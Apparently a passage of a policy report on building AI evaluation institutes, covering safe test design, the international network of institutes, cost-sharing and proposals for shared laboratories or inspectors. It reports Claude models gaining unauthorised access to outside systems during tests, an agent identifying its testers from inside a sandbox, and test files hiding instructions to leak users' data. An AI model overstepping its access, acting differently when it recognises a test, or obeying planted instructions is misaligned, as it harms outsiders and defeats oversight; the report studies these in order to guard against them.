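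After the AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, it needed about two months to resume most testing. It tightened internet access, added live monitoring and, with help from the NCSC, reassessed how it designed its tests. Its simulated supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra is an example of a safer design, because the model could not affect anyone outside the simulation. However, a model may behave differently if it detects signs that a test is simulated.

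Developers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of model activity and missed the fourth case, which dated from January. Staff found the missing records in August while preparing material for METR, so the prospect of an outside review was useful even before the review took place.

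### What safe testing demands of a new institute

A new institute should keep dangerous tests offline by default and require staff to justify any exception. Someone must be able to watch a test as it runs and stop it at any time. Staff should also check that a model can solve the task in the intended way. These precautions should work even if the model misbehaves or recognises the test. In one AISI experiment, an agent inside a restricted environment identified the institute by name.

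The institute also needs a plan for when these precautions fail. It should keep complete records, know whom to warn, and be able to stop a test without losing evidence. After its incident, UK AISI contacted affected parties and began checking older tests for similar behaviour. Australia's government has published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

All this work takes staff away from designing tests. Even UK AISI needed a national agency's help to make its first set of changes. A smaller institute could sensibly start with fully simulated exercises and offline tests of open-weight models, then add riskier tests once its security team has practised stopping one.

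France's institute recommends choosing those first tests by identifying the decision each test will inform, and what result would change it, before spending scarce time and computing power. An institute that does this can also judge whether it needs a dangerous test at all. For example, an institute advising hospitals on how quickly to install security updates might learn enough from an open-weight model running offline.

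## Should countries share one institution or link national ones?

A government that can't do everything itself can divide the work with others in at least four ways. It can link its institute to other countries' institutes, help pay for a shared evaluator, help pay for a shared alignment laboratory, or join other governments in developing a frontier model. Germany could take part in all four, but these efforts would compete for the same money and people.

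| Design | Cost | Time to first results | Access to closed models | Secrecy | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked national institutes | From about C$10 million a year (Canada) to £66 million (Britain) for each country | Months | Whatever each institute has negotiated | Easy, because members choose what to share | Each government controls its own institute |
| Shared evaluator | €100 million a year in the example below | One to three years, or longer with a treaty | Needs developers' consent or a legal demand | Hard, because members want to see what they paid for | A board of members |
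| Shared alignment laboratory | Perhaps €50 million a year | One to three years | Not needed for most work | Easy, because it can publish most results | Members and scientists |
| Joint frontier developer | €30–35 billion over three years | Several years | Has its own model, but no right to test others | Very hard, because the model itself needs protection | Members, probably led by the largest payers |

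The times are rough estimates, as is the laboratory's cost.

### What linked institutes have done together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany did not have its own seat when the UK's institute listed the members in July 2026.

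The Network has published three joint tests. The first was a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, tested models in ten languages and assessed their hacking skills. The third, in July 2025, examined AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts of that test. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the other on cybersecurity.

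Singapore's part tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and a model passed by refusing. Others were harmless but involved a file with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's private data to a stranger. A model passed those by ignoring the instruction. Averaged across languages, the larger model passed 46% of tasks and the smaller one 23%.

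These low scores probably overstate the danger. A model could fail some harmless tasks because it could not use a tool correctly, and about 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures. The testers also ran each combination of model and language only once. Seah and colleagues present the exercise mainly as a way to learn how to test agents, and it was more successful at that.

The most useful result concerns the AI models that institutes often use to judge other models, because people are too slow to read thousands of transcripts. In this exercise, human annotators checked the verdicts of two such judges. One disagreed with them on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and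 Kiswahili, so an institute in Nairobi that relied on an automated judge could miss a lot of bad behaviour. A single institute would have struggled to discover this, because few have staff who can check transcripts in nine languages.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later joint exercise published by the Network. Some members have since worked in pairs. South Korea and Singapore tested whether agents could do common office tasks without leaking data (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). The British and American institutes jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

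The Network now concentrates on guidance. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement from early 2026, including that evaluators should estimate their uncertainty and test across languages. Members and companies could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be. This work is slow, but if two institutes report their methods in the same way, a third can tell whether their results are comparable.

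### Is the United States still taking part?

The United States is still a member of the Network, but it plays a smaller part in the joint tests than it used to. In February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that CAISI, the American institute, had founded the Network and had hosted members in San Diego two months earlier. In July, AISI still listed the United States as a member.

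Sources disagree on whether the United States took part in the language test. It led the earlier pilot with Britain and Singapore, and it did not take part in the later agent test. Adan and colleagues count all ten members as participants in the language test, but the title page of *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) names only nine, without the United States. American staff may have helped at the start and left before the others published, but this explanation appears in neither source.

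Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, reported that Britain would take over leadership of the Network from the United States after November 2025. The head of the South Korean institute told Yoo that members had discussed a new name after the British and American institutes changed theirs, but some had opposed it. Later that year, the Network adopted its present name and Britain became its coordinator.

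The American government has reasons to stay in the Network. NIST says CAISI takes part to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The Network's July guide for evaluators builds mostly on a NIST document, so the United States can influence how others test without running joint tests itself.

Membership in the Network has not guaranteed access to models. In September, the White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI while Britain was coordinating the Network and the United States was a member. Linked institutes can share methods, but a member that can't get a model from its developer has no right to get the model from another member.

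### Who actually runs the tests?

Adan and colleagues checked the published records of all three exercises to see what each institute did. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the answers. Australia ran its own tests in the two later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests in the agent exercise. The researchers found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises.

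Kenya's role grew between the two tests. In the language test, its staff labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili. For the agent test, they wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools. Canada did similar language work in Cantonese and Farsi, so poverty can't fully explain this division of work. The two institutes may have chosen these roles, and the reports may leave out some of what they did.

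A country could therefore take part in joint testing for years without learning to test a model itself. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead at least one group of tasks, get direct access to the models, and be free to reuse the tools and publish separately. An institute with five staff might reasonably prefer to let Singapore run the tests. But if the institute wants to become independent, it should ask for these terms before it agrees to do any translation.

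### The EU's plan for an evaluator

The EU wants its own evaluator by 2027. In its July action plan on cybersecurity, the European Commission promised a call for proposals to establish "an EU evaluation capacity for AI models", which must cover hacking and may cover other risks, such as those from biotechnology. The new body would test models and safeguards, warn of new risks, and support the AI Office, but it would not certify that models comply with the law.

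The plan includes a plausible route to access. Developers are already expected to use outside evaluators under the code of practice, and the Commission wants to offer them a European one. Developers would then have a reason to give the evaluator access, even though it could not compel them to. But they could equally choose METR or another American organisation. If the European body's income depended on being chosen, it would have a reason to be lenient. The Commission could reduce that problem by funding the body directly and letting the AI Office assign some of its work.

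It is unclear whether the call has opened. The European Commission's July press release, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says only that the Commission "will launch" the call and expects the evaluator to be working in 2027. Neither document gives an opening date, a budget or any rules on partners from outside the EU.

The rules on partners may depend on which EU programme funds the work. Britain, Canada and South Korea have joined at least part of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, but they have a smaller role in Digital Europe, which pays for deploying technology. Both programmes allow the Commission to exclude outside organisations on security grounds. Excluding British organisations would shut out UK AISI and Apollo Research, which have more experience of testing frontier models than any comparable body in the EU.

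### What would five countries each pay?

The table shows what Germany, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Portugal would each pay if they set up an evaluator costing €100 million a year and divided the bill by national income, as CERN's members do. The example is illustrative, and the national incomes are rounded. The last column compares each share with the €75 million a year that Bitkom proposes for DE-AISI.

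| Country | National income | Share of €100 million | Compared with a €75 million national institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €4.4 trillion | €42.7 million | 57% |
| France | €2.9 trillion | €28.2 million | 38% |
| Spain | €1.6 trillion | €15.5 million | 21% |
| Netherlands | €1.1 trillion | €10.7 million | 14% |
| Portugal | €0.3 trillion | €2.9 million | 4% |

Five separate institutes of that size would cost €375 million a year, so sharing one looks like good value, especially for Portugal. Portugal's €2.9 million would pay for perhaps ten or fifteen specialists at home, and they could not build anything like Zero Energy.

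The savings are a little smaller than they look, because Portugal would still need a few people in Lisbon to explain the results to its banks and hospitals. Ten staff at €200,000 each, including overheads, would add €2 million and bring its total to €4.9 million.

Germany has the weakest reason to join. It has already decided to build DE-AISI, so the shared evaluator would cost it an extra €42.7 million for work that partly duplicates its own. If Germany stayed out and the budget remained the same, France would pay €49 million, Spain €27 million, the Netherlands €19 million and Portugal €5 million. France, which also has a national institute, might then leave. If it did, Spain's share would rise to €53 million, and Spain might prefer to build its own institute.

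The founders could make the shared body more attractive to the large countries by having it do what national institutes don't, such as maintaining simulated networks that all of them use or testing models in languages that no single institute covers. They could also start with a smaller budget. A group without Germany and France might manage with €40 million, of which Spain would pay about €21 million, the Netherlands €15 million and Portugal €4 million.

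Voting would be another difficulty. If each of the five members had one vote, Germany would pay 43% of the bill but have 20% of the votes. CERN's members accept a similar arrangement, but a government might be less willing to let four others decide who learned that a new model could break into its country's banks.

### A shared alignment laboratory

Alignment research is easier to share than evaluation because most of it doesn't depend on closed models and members would have few secrets to argue over.

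The case for a shared research laboratory is less clear. CERN's twelve founding countries shared an accelerator because they could not each afford one, but many universities could run a serious alignment experiment with a grant. A European fund modelled on the Alignment Project could begin within months, while governments might take a year or two to choose a site for a laboratory.

A laboratory would have two advantages over a fund. It could put a few senior researchers in the same building as many junior ones, which matters because supervisors are scarce, and it could run larger experiments. With €50 million a year, it could spend half on 100 staff, at €250,000 each including overheads. At about $3 per chip-hour, the other half would buy more than 9 million chip-hours, or about 4.5% of the annual capacity of Germany's JUPITER supercomputer. That would be enough to train many small models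 or fine-tune some very large ones, but not to train a frontier model.

The European Commission already has a programme that sounds similar, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which it launched as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million. RAISE is a "virtual institute" that pools computing, data, people and research funding. It supports research on AI itself and the use of AI in other sciences, such as the search for new materials.

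People who want a real CERN for AI object that RAISE isn't one, and they are right that it lacks the most visible of the six features Hoos and Irgens attribute to CERN: a founding treaty and a single site where researchers work together. Its pilot budget is about 0.3% of what Juijn and colleagues propose for a CERN for AI. A virtual institute could still be a good way to fund alignment research. The more serious problem for this purpose is that RAISE covers all of science, so alignment could easily get only a small part of the money. The Commission could fix that by reserving a fixed amount for alignment.

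### Building a frontier model together

Other proposals would have governments develop frontier models themselves. Juijn and colleagues, writing for the International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank, want the EU to spend €30–35 billion over three years on a "CERN for AI". The budget is meant to secure competitive computing power, which they think no single European government or company could afford. Researchers would work in one place, with one to five computing centres elsewhere. Companies could contribute after screening, and like-minded countries outside the EU could join.

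The institution's main scientific task would be making AI trustworthy, so it would be an alignment laboratory as well as a developer. Juijn and colleagues argue that Europe cannot leave this work to foreign companies or rely on regulation alone to achieve it.

The Oxford memo by Abecassis and colleagues has a similar aim but starts with "bridge powers", its term for countries with substantial AI resources that are not at the frontier. It proposes that they pool their computing, researchers and data. Training a model costs the same whether five million or five hundred million people use it, so ten countries can save money by sharing one training run instead of each paying for its own. The cost of running the model grows with the number of people who use it, so each country can pay for its own users.

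The memo projects how quickly these costs will rise.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

Europe could afford a project on this scale. Spending €35 billion over three years would take about 0.065% of the EU's economic output each year. But at the price projected for 2028, that would buy fewer than two leading clusters, not counting staff or electricity, and American companies would presumably have started building something larger by then.

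The other G7 countries also start far behind the United States in computing power. By the memo's count, in October 2025 they had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues expect large new European computing centres to help, but accept that bridge powers cannot match American spending in the short term. They hope better methods will compensate, and point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which spent less than the leading companies. However, they say both companies' models performed below the frontier, so these examples are better evidence that bridge powers could build a good model cheaply than that they could build a leading one.

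Abecassis and colleagues reject reliance on open-weight models partly because of the delay. Their better argument is that governments may stop companies from releasing the most dangerous models. If that happened, a country with no AI developer of its own could lose its main alternative to American products.

Like a national champion, a joint developer could try safety methods during training, but its members would still need independent evaluators and would gain no right to test American models. For the price of Juijn and colleagues' proposal, Europe could run, for three years, about 155 institutes of the size Bitkom wants. A joint developer may have economic merits, but it is the wrong place to start if the aim is credible testing.

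### Would inspectors be more useful than a laboratory?

Another objection to a CERN for AI is that the world has plenty of AI laboratories but no inspectors. The usual precedent for inspection is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff visit nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. An AI equivalent might check whether a developer had secretly trained a larger model than it declared, or whether it kept dangerous models contained, which a European laboratory would not necessarily learn from its own research.

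This objection is right about what is missing, but international inspectors need the consent of the governments they inspect. IAEA inspectors can enter a country because its government has signed an agreement with the agency, and the five officially recognised nuclear powers largely choose which civilian sites to open to them. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002. An AI inspectorate that the United States and China had not joined could visit Mistral in Paris and Cohere in Toronto, but not the companies with the strongest models.

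American consent looks unlikely for now. In September 2026, Canada and 19 other countries called at the United Nations for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). The EU's AI Office is currently the closest thing to an AI inspector. It can demand access to models sold in the EU but has not publicly used that power.

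AI inspectors would have nothing as simple to measure as uranium. A laboratory could develop methods for them, starting with ways to verify how much computing a developer has used. The laboratory and the inspectorate would therefore complement each other, but governments could start the research without waiting for an agreement with the United States or China.

Some people doubt that countries without frontier developers have enough leverage to get such an agreement. They control few of the chips and none of the leading closed models. Google DeepMind's British operations are a partial exception, but they belong to an American company. These countries also had no say in the June ban.

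Countries outside the United States probably have the most leverage in trade. The EU can decide what AI developers sell to its 450 million people, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But a threat to withhold those machines would be hard to carry out, partly because they contain American components, and it would invite retaliation. Access to the EU's market is easier to use as leverage because the law already sets conditions for selling there. Good testing can make developers want to cooperate, but it provides less leverage than trade. Small countries have little leverage of any kind by themselves, and gaining more is a better reason for them to join a group than saving money.

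### What the Canadian, British and African proposals offer

Three current ideas could help countries that can't afford their own institute, but none would provide a full testing team soon.

Canada's government wants a global board for AI safety, which it calls a Technology Stability Board. In September, AI minister Evan Solomon said he had talked to his foreign counterparts about setting up an organisation (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December he told reporters in Ottawa that something had to be set up very quickly. Prime Minister Mark Carney has also been promoting the idea (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

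The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to watch for dangers to the financial system and agree on standards, which its members then apply through their own laws. If Canada copied it closely, the new board would link national institutes and would not test models itself. A country without an institute could get early warnings and ready-made rules from it at very little cost.

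A board limited to the G7 would leave out Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, which already do useful testing. The Financial Stability Board runs regional groups for countries outside its main membership, and an AI board could do the same. If the United States joined, the board might get better information from developers but would find criticising American policy harder.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would be a set of commitments on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would seek it during its 2027 G20 presidency.

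For a country without testers, disclosure could be the most valuable part of a G20 agreement. If developers had to report dangerous incidents to every participating government, a health ministry in Ghana could learn about a new kind of attack on hospitals without testing anything itself. The African Union is a member of the G20, so African governments would at least be jointly represented in the negotiations. But the United States and China are members too, and an agreement that both accept may be vague. Most countries would also still depend on Britain, the United States or a private evaluator to carry out the independent checks.

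An African institute would address the lack of testers more directly. Several countries would share a permanent team and choose which dangers it studies. Adan and colleagues don't give a detailed plan for one, but they recommend multi-year funding, dedicated computing power and African control over priorities.

They base this on a study of twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa, all of which ran on temporary resources. IrokoBench, a test of models in African languages, depended on five separate short-term sources of computing. Its team could publish a good benchmark but had no secure way to repeat it on every new model. Only two of the twelve projects were highly independent, and both controlled their own design and resources.

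Sunbird AI in Uganda used only about 20 chip-hours for a study of speech recognition. In another project, researchers in Barcelona used a single consumer graphics chip to evaluate a system for reading pregnancy scans from five African countries. African hospitals supplied the scans, but African institutions neither designed the study nor analysed the results. Useful local tests therefore don't always need much hardware, but they do need staff who will still be there to test the next model.

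An African institute could sensibly begin by testing whether widely used models help people commit mobile-money fraud in Kiswahili or give dangerous medical advice in Yoruba, rather than with something like Zero Energy. Larger institutes are badly placed to run such tests, as the unreliability of the automated judges showed. The tests could often use released products and open-weight models, so the institute could start without special permission from a developer.

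Sharing one institution would bring the same disputes over sites, votes and payments as in Europe, among governments with much less money. Building on Kenya's institute could avoid a long negotiation. Adan and colleagues say it already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public record of dedicated computing power. A few neighbours or donors could pay for computers and send staff to work there, provided the donors could not choose the tests or withdraw the computers when they disliked a result.
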